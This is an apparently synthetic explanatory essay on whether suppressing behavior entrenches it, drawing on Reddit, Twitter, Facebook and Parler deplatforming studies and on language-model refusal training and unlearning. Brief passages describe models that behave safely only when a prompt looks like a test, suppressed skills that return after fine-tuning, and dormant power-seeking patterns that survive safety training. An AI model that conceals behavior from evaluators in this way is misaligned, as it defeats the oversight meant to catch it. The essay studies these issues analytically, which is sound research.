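# When suppressing a behavior entrenches it, from content moderation to adversarial training

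## Suppressing a behavior and removing it

Social platforms, governments and AI developers mostly use pressure to stop behavior they don't want. They delete the post, ban the book, or train the model until it stops giving the bad answer. Sometimes the behavior goes away, but it can also turn up in another place, stop only where somebody is checking, or come back later. People have also long suspected that suppressing a behavior can make it stronger than if it had been left alone. The evidence comes from research on content moderation, censorship and thought suppression, and more recently from experiments on language models.

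Suppose two language models give the same answers on a safety test. The first never encountered a certain bad habit in training. The second learned the habit, and its developer then trained it out. Telling the two models apart would require evidence other than their test answers.

One option is to train both models a little further on the same examples of the bad habit and compare how fast each learns it. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote et al., 2025) reports roughly this experiment with small models. One model had learned the unwanted skill and was then trained to match the outputs of a never-taught model. It matched them almost perfectly, but still relearned the skill much faster than the never-taught model learned it. A model can therefore retain something of a skill even when none of its answers on the test show it.

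### How developers and moderators apply pressure

A developer builds a language model in stages. The first stage, pretraining, adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) so that it can predict what comes next in an enormous body of text. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any kind of text, including kinds the developer doesn't want.

Post-training comes next, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides it into a few techniques. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Reinforcement learning makes the model's desirable outputs more likely by rewarding them and its undesirable outputs less likely by penalizing them. When the rewards are based on people's judgments of the outputs, the technique is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

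Refusal training uses these techniques to teach a model to decline certain requests. In adversarial training, people or other models search for inputs that make the model misbehave, and the developer trains it to behave well on them. These inputs often include jailbreaks, which get a model to do what it was trained to refuse. All these methods ordinarily reward or correct the model's output rather than the computation that produced it, because nobody can simply read that computation off the weights.

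A moderator's tools range from mild to drastic. *Investigating the heterogeneous effects of a massive content moderation intervention via Difference-in-Differences* (Cima, Tessa and colleagues, 2024) describes most of them. The mildest are warning messages and labels on disputed posts. Stronger measures include deleting a post, or restricting a community by removing some posting privileges or its revenue. Reddit, a site made up of thousands of topic forums, also uses quarantine, which removes a forum from search results and makes visitors opt in before they can read it. The most drastic measure is deplatforming, the permanent ban of a user, a community or a whole service. Deleting a post affects little else, but banning a community also destroys the place where its members met and encouraged each other, which may have been part of what produced the posts.

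### What can happen to a behavior under pressure

Suppression makes a behavior less frequent but leaves what produces it in place. For example, a model may refuse to explain how to make a poison while the chemistry remains stored in its weights. Removal leaves the system as it would be if it had never acquired the behavior, as when a developer discards the model and trains a new one without the chemistry texts. Suppression can still be easy and lasting, and it often achieves everything the people using it wanted.

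Entrenchment occurs when suppressing a behavior leaves it more frequent, more intense or harder to remove than if nobody had done anything. For example, a user who is warned about abuse might then post more of it than he would have without the warning. Five other outcomes are easy to confuse with entrenchment.

| Term | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement | The behavior continues in another place | Members of a banned forum reopen it on another site |
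| Backlash | The prohibition itself increases interest in the forbidden thing, or the wish to do it | A novel sells out the week after a school board bans it |
| Concealment | The behavior stops where somebody checks it and continues elsewhere, with or without intent | A model writes safe code when a prompt looks like a test, and unsafe code otherwise |
| Relapse | A suppressed behavior returns after later training, the passage of time or a change of setting | A few steps of fine-tuning bring back a skill that a developer had trained away |
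| Adaptation | People on the receiving end of a rule change their conduct to get round it | Posters misspell a word that a filter blocks |

A behavior can survive suppression, or return after it, without being entrenched. Suppose a model misbehaves on 40 of 100 prompts, and corrective training reduces this to 2. A customer then fine-tunes the model for an unrelated purpose, and the figure rises to 25. This relapse matters to anyone who relied on the lower figure. But if a copy that never had the corrective training still misbehaves on 40 prompts after the same fine-tuning, the correction did some good even after it partly wore off. Entrenchment would require a figure above 40, or evidence that the behavior has become harder to train out than it was at the start.

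Displacement isn't necessarily entrenchment either. A forum that survives a ban by moving to a site with a tenth of the readers may well be weaker than before. Backlash comes closest to entrenchment, but a burst of curiosity about a banned book doesn't qualify if it passes in a week and the book ends up with fewer readers than it would have had without the ban.

### The retraining standard

Machine unlearning, the field that tries to make trained models forget things, has the most exact version of the counterfactual "had it never acquired the behavior." The field developed around privacy law, as researchers asked what the European right to have a company erase one's personal data should mean for a model already trained on that data.

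Write D for the training data, F for the part to forget (the "forget set"), and A for the training procedure. The ideal result is A(D \ F), a model trained from scratch on everything except F. Training involves chance, in the starting weights and in the order of the examples, so the same procedure gives a slightly different model on every run. For that reason the standard compares probability distributions over models and not two single models. An unlearning method is exact if the models it yields have the same distribution as retrained ones. The usual approximate version allows a gap, whose size depends on two small numbers, ε and δ. For every set R of possible models,

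Pr[retrained model is in R] ≤ e^ε × Pr[unlearned model is in R] + δ,

and the same must hold with the two models swapped. If both numbers are zero, the distributions are identical. If ε is 0.1 and δ is zero, no outcome can be more than about 10.5% likelier under one procedure than under the other. For large language models this remains an ideal. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) calls exact unlearning computationally infeasible at that scale, and practical methods, as *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (2026) explains, settle for adjusting the existing weights to score well on a "forget" objective and a "retain" objective at once.

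The standard does not require a model to fail on the forgotten material. If the remaining data are enough to work out an answer, the retrained model will give it, and so should the unlearned one. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an image model whose training data held no copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse, only personal photographs in which he appears. The model can still produce him on request. Removing data therefore doesn't guarantee that an output disappears, and the data's influence remains if only the output is blocked. The never-taught model in the opening example might also misbehave occasionally, having pieced the habit together from other things it learned.

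Choosing what to put in F is also difficult. Suppose a training set contains many thousands of examples of flattery and a developer has found 200 of them. Retraining without those 200 would change almost nothing, because the model would still learn flattery from the rest. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) defines untraining as removing the influence of the given examples, and unlearning as removing the whole behavior they represent. The standard for unlearning is a model that never trained on any instance of that behavior.

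Removal, as defined above, matches this notion of unlearning and has the same difficulties, which Triantafillou and colleagues acknowledge. In practice, it may be impossible to list every example of a behavior, and a very general ability, such as detecting edges in images, may not correspond to any natural set of examples. It isn't clear what "never having acquired" such an ability would mean.

Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position: The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs*, would use the word the other way round. They want to keep "unlearning" for the deletion of a precisely specified set of data, judged against a retrained model, and to find other names for the rest. The quarrel over the word matters less than their survey of what researchers have been using it for:

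- lowering the probability of particular outputs
- scrambling the model's internal activations on a topic, so that its answers there become useless
- overwriting one fact with another
- training the model to reply that it doesn't know
- placing filters around a model whose weights stay as they were

None of these is meant to reproduce the model that retraining would have produced. Most of them only suppress the behavior, and Bogen and colleagues likewise conclude that most unlearning methods for generative AI work on outputs.

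Yoon and colleagues also explain why the confusion persists. Many benchmarks count a model as having forgotten a topic when its answers no longer overlap with a reference answer. A model that refuses every question on the topic gets a perfect score, while a properly retrained model scores worse because it would often give a partly right answer. The methods that block answers most reliably therefore score highest.

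Yoon and colleagues accept that stopping a model from answering is enough when the only goal is to control its output. A company worried about embarrassing replies seems to have no use for a theorem about distributions of weights. More is needed when the forgetting has to hold up under rephrased questions or later fine-tuning, or when the data gave the model a general skill that it can use without repeating the data.

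### Why pressure might change only the surface

Writers on very different subjects seem to give the same explanation for why pressure so often suppresses a behavior without removing it. They seldom give it in full, so what follows is a reconstruction.

1. Pressure acts on a visible sign of the behavior.
2. The sign can come apart from its cause.
3. Changing the sign costs less than changing the cause.
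4. So pressure changes the sign and leaves the cause where it was.

The conclusion also follows only if whatever is under pressure escapes it in the easiest way, or close to it. Each premise holds in some cases but not all.

The first claim is false when the pressure acts on the cause of the behavior. For example, a developer who filters pretraining data changes what the model learns from rather than grading its outputs. Banning a community may be a mixed case if the community made its members abusive.

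The second premise is false when only the good cause can produce the good sign, or when the sign was the whole problem. If a filter stops an automated account from flooding a forum with advertisements, nobody worries about whether the account is still trying to post them. A developer can also try to make the premise false by choosing a sign that is harder to fake. The speed at which a model relearns the suppressed behavior, for example, is much harder to fake than a score on a fixed test.

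Only the third premise has a worked-out theory behind it. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) studies people who adjust to a decision rule, such as job applicants who learn that an employer's software counts contributions to open-source projects. The paper calls an applicant's response gaming if it raises the software's prediction but not her skill, and improvement if it raises both. It shows by a small example that a rule which looks only at a sign of skill can still lead to improvement.

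In the example, a cause X produces a quality Y, and Y produces a sign Z. The rule rewards only Z. People can change X, Z or both, and the effort required is ½(C₁₁a² + 2C₁₂ab + C₂₂b²), where a is the change in X, b is the change in Z, and the coefficients are scaled so that C₁₁C₂₂ − C₁₂² = 1. Someone who weighs the reward against the effort will change Z by C₁₁ and X by −C₁₂. The change in the cause therefore depends on C₁₂, which measures how changing one affects the effort of changing the other. If C₁₂ is zero, the person changes only the sign, as the general argument predicts. If it is negative, raising both together takes less effort than raising them separately, so the cause improves even though the rule doesn't reward it. With C₁₁ = 1, C₁₂ = −0.5 and C₂₂ = 1.25, the sign goes up by 1 and the cause by 0.5.

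In the formula's third case, C₁₂ is positive, and the easiest way to raise the sign makes the cause worse. An applicant is in this position if she pads her public record with trivial contributions in hours she would otherwise have spent learning to program. This is about as close as the theory comes to entrenchment. The four-step argument concludes only that the cause stays where it was. To show entrenchment, it would need a further premise, that the pressure strengthens the cause or makes it harder to reach, and that premise needs its own evidence.

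How far any of this carries over to language models is uncertain. Training has no direct equivalent of what the applicant gives up. The nearest counterpart is probably how far the weights have to move before the score improves. Blocking an output plausibly often takes a smaller change to the weights than removing the underlying skill, but experiments have to establish whether it does in each case.

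A 2026 forum essay argues for a strong version of the thesis about models, in which safety training leaves harmful "anti-patterns" such as power-seeking reasoning dormant in the weights, cut off from anything that could recognize and correct them. The essay proposes training on texts that present the anti-pattern together with a recognition of what is wrong with it. To test the hypothesis, it suggests prompting both kinds of model adversarially and examining their internal activity. The anti-pattern's circuits should activate alone in a conventionally trained model, but alongside corrective circuits in the other kind. The essay accepts that the hypothesis is wrong if the two look the same.

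It is a fair test of a hypothesis that so far rests mostly on analogies with the immune system and with forests where firefighters put out every small blaze. But a forest that burns worse because of past firefighting is an example of entrenchment, whereas a dormant pattern is only suppressed. The test can't detect entrenchment because it compares two models that have both had safety training, which doesn't show whether either is worse off than a model that had none.

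### Worse than doing nothing?

To show that an intervention removed a behavior, researchers compare the treated system with one that never had the behavior; to show entrenchment, they compare it with an untreated system that did. Comparing the same system before and after the intervention can't show either, because behavior also drifts for unrelated reasons.

The second comparison is fairly easy to make with a language model. The developer keeps a copy from before the corrective training, puts it and the trained model through the same later events, and measures both. A forum's membership can't be copied in this way. In *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?*, Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues (2022) make the general point that nobody observes what would have happened to treated people without the treatment, so it has to be estimated from other people.

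Difference-in-differences is the standard way to do this. *Difference-in-Differences Designs* (Baker, Callaway and colleagues, 2026) calls it "arguably the most popular quasi-experimental research design". It subtracts the change in an untreated group from the change in the treated group over the same period.

Suppose a platform bans a forum, and the rate at which its members write insults elsewhere on the platform falls from 20 per 1,000 comments before the ban to 18 afterwards. Over the same months, the rate in a comparison group of users with no connection to the forum falls from 10 to 6.

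| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the banned forum | 20 | 18 | −2 |
| Comparison group | 10 | 6 | −4 |

The estimate is −2 − (−4) = +2. Insults were falling everywhere, and if the members had followed the general trend, their insults would have fallen to 16 rather than 18. The platform could truthfully announce that insults among them had dropped by a tenth, even though the ban had made things worse. If insults in the comparison group had instead risen from 10 to 15, the same drop to 18 would be a clear success, with seven fewer insults than expected.

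All of this assumes that, without the ban, the two groups would have moved in parallel. Researchers usually check whether they did so in the months before the ban, but Roth and colleagues warn that such checks often lack the statistical power to detect a real difference. The estimate also depends on whether the groups are assumed to change by the same count or the same percentage. In the table, the comparison group's insults fell by 4, or 40%. If the members' insults would also have fallen by 40%, they would have come down to 12, and the estimated harm would be 6 insults instead of 2.

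The method also assumes that people did not react to the ban before it happened, but they often have warning. Cima and colleagues, who apply the method to a mass ban on Reddit in June 2020, could not collect comments from the banned forums for the last weeks before the announcement, because some forums had already gone quiet or been removed. If members calm down before a ban, the "before" figure includes part of its effect, and the ban looks less effective than it was.

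Finally, the ban must not affect the comparison group, which is used to estimate what would have happened without a ban. If members of the banned forum move into the comparison group's forums and start fights, insults rise there. The estimate of how many insults the members would have posted without the ban is then too high, and the ban looks more successful than it was.

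## What bans do on the platform that imposes them

When a platform bans a forum and the forum's former members become less abusive on average, the most abusive members may have left the platform, or those who stayed may have become less abusive. Other users are better off either way, but the members' behavior has changed only in the second case.

Suppose a banned forum has 100 members who also post elsewhere on the site. Twenty of them write 30 insults per 1,000 comments, and the other 80 write 10. After the ban, 15 of the first group quit the site.

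| | Hotheads | Other members | Average per member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the ban | 20, at 30 insults | 80, at 10 | 14.0 |
| 15 hotheads leave, nobody changes | 5, at 30 | 80, at 10 | 11.2 |
| 15 hotheads leave, everyone else gets 10% worse | 5, at 33 | 80, at 11 | 12.3 |

The departures alone lower the average by a fifth. In the last row every remaining member has become more abusive, yet the average is still 12% lower than before the ban. To avoid mistaking departures for better behavior, researchers have to compare the people who stayed with their own earlier comments and count the leavers separately.

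Cima and colleagues studied Reddit's mass ban of June 2020, which closed about 2,000 forums. They followed 16,540 regulars of the 15 most popular ones and scored their comments elsewhere on Reddit with Detoxify, a program that rates the toxicity of a text from 0 to 1. In the seven months after the ban, 2,577 of the regulars (15.6%) posted nothing, compared with about 2% of a comparison group drawn from three large forums on news, politics and general questions.

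Before the ban, the leavers averaged 0.167, the stayers 0.147, and the whole group 0.150. Losing the leavers therefore lowered the average from 0.150 to 0.147. After the ban, the stayers' own average fell by 4.1%, to 0.141. Departures thus account for about a third of the total fall.

### Who leaves

In 14 of the 15 forums, the people who left had been more toxic than those who stayed. Users had also left Reddit after earlier bans. In June 2015 Reddit closed r/fatpeoplehate, a forum for ridiculing pictures of overweight people that had over 150,000 subscribers, and in August it closed r/CoonTown, a smaller racist forum. In *You Can't Stay Here*, Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan and colleagues (2017) matched people who had posted in these two forums with otherwise similar Reddit users and compared how the two groups changed. More of the forums' members left the site than the researchers expected.

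A newer study of the 2020 ban seems to contradict the finding that 2,577 accounts went silent. Di Lizia and Shevchenko (2026), in *Can hate speech be banned online?*, report that the ban did not drive members away, and that the most active members of the banned forums wrote about 10% more comments on the rest of Reddit afterwards.

Politics probably explains part of the difference between the two studies' results. Di Lizia and Shevchenko trace the increase to members of left-wing forums, and Cima and colleagues' comment counts show the same split. Commenting fell across their data after June 2020, with the comparison group's output dropping to 72% of its earlier volume. Regulars of r/chapotraphouse, a left-wing forum and the largest one banned, kept up 80% of their commenting elsewhere on Reddit, while regulars of r/the_donald, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump, kept up only 56%. Relative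 to the comparison group, the left-wing regulars became more active and the Trump supporters commented less or left Reddit. The two studies also cover different sets of forums (112 against 15), and a group can lose a sixth of its members while its most active members post more.

Twitter removed about 70,000 accounts within days of the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021. McCabe and colleagues examined the result in *Nature* in 2024, using a panel of more than 500,000 users. *Deplatforming Accounts After the January 6th Insurrection at the US Capitol* (Miller and Hendrix, 2024) reports that misinformation fell because the removed accounts stopped posting it, because their followers reshared less of it, and because other habitual spreaders, such as followers of the QAnon conspiracy theory, quit voluntarily.

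Research Career's *De-platform effect checked* suggests how much the first of these could do alone. Twitter removed 1,361 members of the panel, a quarter of one percent, who had shared nearly 25% of its misinformation, so there could be a large drop even if nobody else changed their behavior. The decline among followers is better evidence of a wider effect, though some of it is automatic because nobody can retweet a removed account. McCabe and colleagues acknowledge that they could not reliably estimate the size of the effects because the attack and the news coverage of it coincided with the bans.

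### Whether the people who stay change

Chandrasekharan and colleagues found that members who stayed on Reddit after its 2015 bans cut their use of hate speech by at least 80%, the largest reported change among users who stay on a platform after a ban.

The size of this figure is partly due to how they measured hate speech. Software picked out the 100 words most distinctive of each banned forum. Raters then read examples of each word in use and kept only those used mostly as hate speech, which left 18 words for r/fatpeoplehate and 23 for r/CoonTown. Each list is precise, but it covers only words distinctive of one forum. When the forum closes, its members may drop the slang and keep insulting the same people in ordinary words or in code, which the list would miss.

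Broader measures of toxic speech show smaller effects. Di Lizia and Shevchenko find that after the 2020 ban, slurs in affected users' comments fell by about 20%, while general toxicity fell by only 4.1%. Perhaps these users mostly gave up the most recognizable forms of hate and stayed about as rude as before.

Researchers can also produce a fall by accident if they count what members wrote in the banned forum before the ban. The total must then drop afterwards, even if those members behave as before on the rest of the site. Di Lizia and Shevchenko say that both earlier Reddit studies included the banned forums, but this is wrong about Cima and colleagues, who compare only comments made elsewhere. If it is true of the 2015 study, part of the 80% fall that study reports is a result of how it counted.

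Di Lizia and Shevchenko provide the best evidence that some people really did change. Someone who moves from a racist forum to a gardening forum will use fewer slurs simply because the topic is different. They therefore compare affected users with other people commenting in the same thread, before and after the ban, and still find a reduction in hateful language. It comes mainly from right-wing members, who wrote fewer homophobic, transphobic and antisemitic comments.

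It is less clear why they changed. The reduction was about the same whether people had done much or little of their commenting in the banned forums. If the forums had been making their members hateful, the heaviest users would probably have improved most. Reddit announced the ban together with a new site-wide rule against hateful content, and members may have taken the closure as a warning. If so, the ban suppressed their slurs without removing whatever produced them.

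The forums that took in the displaced members don't seem to have suffered. Chandrasekharan and colleagues found no significant change in hate speech in forums that received an influx after the 2015 bans, and Di Lizia and Shevchenko found neither significant spillovers nor recreated forums on Reddit after the 2020 bans. Reddit did have to follow up its 2015 bans. Members of r/fatpeoplehate set up replacements, as *Behavior Change in Response to Subreddit Bans and External Events* (2021) recounts, and Reddit quickly banned those too. r/CoonTown, which Reddit left open in June and banned later, gained 2,090 subscriptions on the day of the first bans, according to the Southern Poverty Law Center (2015), an organization that monitors hate groups. The forum had rarely gained more than 100 in a day before then.

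When a platform bans a few leading figures instead of a whole forum, their audience remains and researchers can observe what it does. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Deplatforming as a Moderation Strategy on Twitter* (Jhaver, Boylston and colleagues, 2021) examines Twitter's bans of the conspiracy theorist Alex Jones, the far-right commentator Milo Yiannopoulos and the comedian Owen Benjamin. The study uses 49 million tweets from the six months before and after each ban. Its main method, interrupted time series, projects the earlier trend forward and measures how far the later data differ from it.

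Tweets mentioning the three men fell by 92% on average. Some of that drop is unsurprising, because a banned person posts nothing for others to argue with. Their most ardent supporters, whom Twitter had not banned, provide better evidence of a change in behavior. The supporters' median volume of tweets fell by about 13%, averaged over the three cases, and the median toxicity of those tweets fell by about 6%. The study had no comparison group, so something else may have calmed them down. But Twitter banned Yiannopoulos in July 2016 and Jones in September 2018, so a single outside event can't explain both declines.

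Facebook's removals allow a stronger comparison. *Disrupting hate* (Thomas and Wahedi, 2023), written by two employees of Facebook's owner, Meta, examines six operations against hate organizations. In each, Facebook removed several hundred core members at once. The timing depended on when investigators had gathered enough evidence, not on what the audience was doing, so audiences whose operation had not yet happened could serve as a comparison group for those already affected. The sample was 26,359 people who had seen or engaged with the core members' posts.

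The removed members' audience had been viewing 4.9 pieces of hateful content a day, and the removals cut this by nearly half a piece. Viewing still fell when Thomas and Wahedi excluded everything the removed members had written, so the audience did not find the same amount of hate elsewhere on Facebook.

The audience's posts changed less. On average, its members posted slightly less hateful content per day, but they also posted less overall, and the hateful share stayed the same. A drop in the average number of hateful posts per person can therefore mean that users became less hateful, posted less of everything, or left.

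### The users who got worse

Unlike the Facebook audience as a whole, the quarter that had viewed the most material from the removed members saw and posted more hateful content in the weeks after the removals. Thomas and Wahedi then extended the data from 44 days to 73 and added a comparison group of Facebook users with similar habits who had not followed the organizations. Over the longer period, the removals eventually reduced the hateful content that the closest followers saw and posted as well. The early rise appeared under most but not all of the statistical methods. If it was real, the removals increased this group's hateful behavior, but for less than two months.

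On Reddit, most of the people who stayed after the 2020 ban changed little, but about 5% of them had their toxicity scores rise by more than 0.1. Cima and colleagues describe this as an increase of over 70%, a figure they get by dividing 0.1 by the group's average score. An individual's increase relative to their own earlier score could be very different. Someone who went from 0.02 to 0.13 would have become several times more toxic while still scoring below the group's average, whereas going from 0.40 to 0.51 would be an increase of just over a quarter.

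This minority affects the headline figure. *The Great Ban* (Cima, Trujillo and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study with no comparison group, put the fall among stayers at 6.6%, rather than the later version's 4.1%. The earlier version used medians and the later one used means, and a few people who get much worse raise a mean but barely change a median. Adding the comparison group explains little of the difference, because that group hardly changed (from 0.120 to 0.119). The later paper's estimates for single forums also need care. For r/consumeproduct, it shows the average rising from 0.158 to 0.160 but reports an estimated fall of 0.009, and the comparison group changed too little to explain the discrepancy.

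Some of the evidence that looks most like entrenchment in this minority is a product of the scale. Among people whose score moved by more than 0.25, the increases outweighed the decreases in 11 of the 15 forums. But a typical member started at about 0.15 and couldn't fall by 0.25, because the scale stops at zero. Big changes will therefore be mostly increases whatever the cause, and they were mostly increases in the comparison group too.

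Noise must account for some of the rest. An average over a few dozen comments varies more than an average over a thousand, and the banned forums' regulars wrote about half as many comments per person as the comparison group. But noise is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the escalating minority still appeared when Cima and colleagues repeated the analysis on people who had posted steadily before and after the ban, and when they separately counted toxic comments instead of averaging scores.

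Changes of more than 0.25 were also rarer in the comparison group, at 0.13% to 0.22% of users. Among the banned forums, the rate reached almost 6% for r/gendercritical, although large decreases outweighed large increases there.

Regression to the mean is the tendency of an unusually high or low measurement to be followed by a more ordinary one. Someone who happened to be unusually civil before the ban would seem to get worse after it, and this surely describes some of the 5%. But regression would also make unusually toxic users look better, so it shouldn't widen the spread of scores. Yet the standard deviation among stayers rose from 0.083 to 0.101, while the comparison group's rose from 0.067 to 0.073.

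A rise in scores could also have a cause other than resentment, because the "before" scores leave out the banned forums. A user who was vicious in r/the_donald and polite everywhere else would start with a low score. If he then wrote in r/politics the way he had in r/the_donald, his score would rise sharply. To distinguish this displacement within Reddit from entrenchment, researchers would have to compare everything each person wrote before the ban with everything they wrote after it.

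So some members probably got worse in the places that Cima and colleagues studied, but entrenchment is only one explanation. The damage was limited, since only 16% of stayers became both more toxic and more active, while 38% became less toxic and less active. Toxicity stayed flat overall for the seven months after the ban, with no sign of the recovery seen on Facebook.

Buntain and Snegovaya (2025), in *Post-January 6 deplatforming shows long-term effects on ideological polarization among Twitter users*, did find a short-lived reaction after Twitter removed accounts in January 2021. They studied Twitter users whom they had surveyed around the time of the 2020 election and whose accounts they knew. They scored the political slant of the news sites each person linked to, and matched 762 of these people with Reddit accounts that had shared similar news. Right after the removals, the Twitter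 users' links became more extreme, by about the distance between the *Washington Post* and *HuffPost*, while links on Reddit became less extreme. Buntain and Snegovaya estimate that the Twitter users' links returned to their earlier level of extremity within a few weeks.

This analysis included only people who shared news in both 2020 and 2021, so accounts that had disappeared by the start of 2021 can't explain the drift toward the center. The researchers don't consider the removals the proven cause, because users of the two sites may have reacted differently to the attack itself.

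### When the platform lifts the ban

Restoring a banned account tests whether the behavior had disappeared or was only suppressed. If the behavior returned, that would suggest entrenchment only if it was stronger than it would have been without the ban.

The data in *Explaining Twitter's inability to effectively moderate content during the COVID-19 pandemic* (2025) include such a reversal. Broniatowski, Zhong and colleagues collected over 400 million tweets about COVID vaccines from February 2020 to December 2022 and sorted the accounts into 25 communities by who retweeted whom. They forecast each community's share of the tweets from earlier data and compared the forecast with the actual share.

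One community included the accounts of Donald Trump and other leading figures on the American right. After the removals of January 2021, the odds that a tweet came from this community dropped to 0.14 times the forecast. In the period starting in March 2021, when Twitter began suspending accounts that repeatedly broke its rules on medical misinformation, the odds were still only 0.36 times the forecast. Twitter restored Trump's account in November 2022, and the community's share rose again, with an odds ratio of 1.85. Broniatowski and colleagues call this a partial reversal. It looks like suppression wearing off, and gives no sign that the ban had made the community more active than it would otherwise have been.

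This evidence is thin, however. The data end in mid-December 2022, only weeks after the restoration. Twitter also stopped enforcing its rules on COVID misinformation on November 23, so the data can't separate the effect of restoring one account from the effect of relaxed moderation. And a community's share can rise because its old members return to their habits or because the news brings in other people.

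The neighboring communities are a bigger worry. From March 2021, the odds of a tweet coming from right-wing influencers were 3.6 times the forecast, and from right-wing commentators 2.7 times. Tweets from both groups also drew more retweets per follower and linked to lower-quality websites than before. If the removals caused this, they strengthened these communities while quieting the one they targeted.

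Some of the increase is arithmetic, because the communities' shares add up to 100%, so when one community goes quiet, the others' shares rise. The forecasts may also be unreliable. They rest largely on tweets from 2020, before most people were offered a vaccine, and the rollout began within weeks of Twitter's new policies. Broniatowski and colleagues think it implausible that an outside event could have affected only the vaccine skeptics, so strongly and for so long. But mass vaccination gave skeptics much more to object to than they had in 2020, and it continued for as long as the policies did. Broniatowski and colleagues do not say that the policies caused the growth, and conclude that the policies were at best effective in the short term.

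## Where banned users and communities go

People banned from one platform can continue on another. Displacement, strictly measured, is the extra activity that a ban causes elsewhere. If someone already wrote on both Reddit and a fringe site, and keeps writing on the fringe site at the same rate after a Reddit ban, none of that writing counts as displacement. The ban reduces the total amount of the behavior if the extra activity elsewhere is smaller than the loss on the platform. If it is larger, the ban has entrenched the behavior by producing more of it than there would have been otherwise.

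The total depends on how many people move, what each does afterwards, and how many others see it. Suppose a forum has 1,000 members who each write 5 toxic posts a month, and 200 people read each post. The table compares two places the members might go after a ban.

| | Members | Toxic posts per member | Toxic posts in total | Readers per post | Times somebody reads a toxic post |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
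| Before the ban | 1,000 | 5 | 5,000 | 200 | 1,000,000 |
| Move to a small site | 300 | 12 | 3,600 | 50 | 180,000 |
| Move to a popular app | 900 | 4 | 3,600 | 400 | 1,440,000 |

On the small site, people read toxic posts 82% less often than before, even though the average member writes more than twice as many. Studying only the members would suggest that the ban had backfired. On the popular app, each member has become milder, but people read toxic posts 44% more often.

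### How many people move

Reddit closed r/fatpeoplehate in June 2015 and r/GreatAwakening, a QAnon forum, in September 2018. Many members of both went to Voat, a Reddit clone with almost no moderation. *Online conspiracy communities are more resilient to deplatforming* (Monti, Cinelli and colleagues, 2023) estimates how many of the people who posted in each forum during its last six months took each of four paths.

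| | r/fatpeoplehate (70,739 people) | r/GreatAwakening (24,569 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Stayed on Reddit, did not join Voat | 65% | 29% |
| Stayed on Reddit and joined Voat | 15% | 29% |
| Left Reddit for Voat | 4% | 20% |
| Left Reddit, did not join Voat | 16% | 22% |

To get these figures, they counted the new users of the matching Voat community in the six months after each ban, subtracted the usual number of arrivals, and treated the rest as migrants from Reddit. They then used accounts with the same username on both sites to estimate how many migrants had stopped using Reddit. The method probably overstates migration to Voat, because some new arrivals may have heard about the ban without having posted in the banned forum. It also misses people who went to other sites.

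Even so, these errors can't easily explain so large a difference between the two forums. Monti and colleagues think QAnon was part of its followers' identity, whereas mocking overweight people was a casual pastime. They also checked which members had commented on the same posts before and after the move. On Voat, the QAnon community rebuilt 16.7% of these connections, well above what chance would produce. For r/fatpeoplehate the figure was 9.4%, which chance could explain.

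But Voat had also changed. It was tiny in 2015, and by 2018 it already had several QAnon communities, as Tomašević, Vranić and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reddit Deplatforming and Toxicity Dynamics on Generalist Voat Communities*. With only two forums to compare, nobody can tell how much of the difference came from the members' devotion and how much from having somewhere to go. QAnon followers who stayed on Reddit also had somewhere to go, and 70% of them posted in r/the_donald after the ban.

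The most complete displacement on record followed the shutdown of an entire social network, Parler, which was popular with the American far right and had around 2.3 million daily users. Amazon stopped hosting it on January 11, 2021, and it came back with another host on February 25. *Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users' activity on fringe social media* (Horta Ribeiro, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2023) used a panel of 112,705 Americans whom the Nielsen Company paid to let it record their browsing. Across the panel, daily use of fringe social media was higher during the shutdown than before it. That could have been a reaction to the news, so the researchers also ran a difference-in-differences analysis comparing 344 people who had used Parler for more than three minutes in December 2020 with 652 similar people who had used other fringe sites instead.

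The shutdown lowered the chance that a Parler user visited Parler on a given day by 7.4 percentage points on desktop computers and 17.6 points on phones. It raised the chance that they visited another fringe site, such as Gab or Rumble, by 10.9 points on desktop computers and 15.9 points on phones. The net effect on their use of fringe sites was small and not statistically significant.

That result is strong evidence against the hope that people would give up and go back to ordinary social media, but it doesn't prove that the net effect was zero. The margins of error on the increases are about five points either way, so a sample of this size could miss a modest decline. The analysis also counts visits, and a person who visits Gab every day may read less there than he did on Parler.

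Banning one famous person may also lead users who weren't banned to visit other sites. Wei and Yang (2025), in *Deplatforming Donald Trump influences platform migration between Twitter and alternative sites*, examined the desktop browsing of 12,400 American Twitter users around January 8, 2021, when Twitter banned Trump. Their page views on alternative sites rose by about 6%, then declined at a rate that would have erased the increase in roughly 40 days. Their Twitter use did not immediately fall, and those who took up alternative sites mostly kept their Twitter habits. The increase in alternative social media use was concentrated among readers of right-leaning news. Among those who had read at least ten pages of the most right-leaning outlets, the share using alternative social media on a given day rose by about 12 percentage points. The same readers visited alternative news sites, such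 as *The Epoch Times*, less than before.

It is hard to say how much of this Trump's ban caused. Wei and Yang left out January 6 and 7 because of the Capitol attack, so their baseline covers only the first five days of the year. Parler also went offline three days after the ban, which sent its users to several of the same sites. Comparisons with YouTube, which banned Trump five days after Twitter did, help rule out the attack as the explanation. They would remove the effect of Parler's shutdown only if the shutdown had affected Twitter and YouTube users equally.

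Buntain, Shapiro and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-platform reactions to the post-January 6 deplatforming*, report that engagement with Gab rose after the January bans and stayed higher. They also report that many users told their audiences on mainstream platforms that they were joining alternative ones. Either the Trump ban or the Parler shutdown could have prompted these announcements.

### What people do after they move

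Users of two of Reddit's best-known forums built replacement sites. Moderators of r/the_donald set up thedonald.win in 2019, after Reddit quarantined the forum, and advertised it in pinned posts. Most members moved in February 2020, when Reddit stopped them from posting, four months before it banned the forum. A core member of r/Incels, a forum for men who blame women and their own looks for their lack of a partner, created incels.co when Reddit banned the forum in November 2017.

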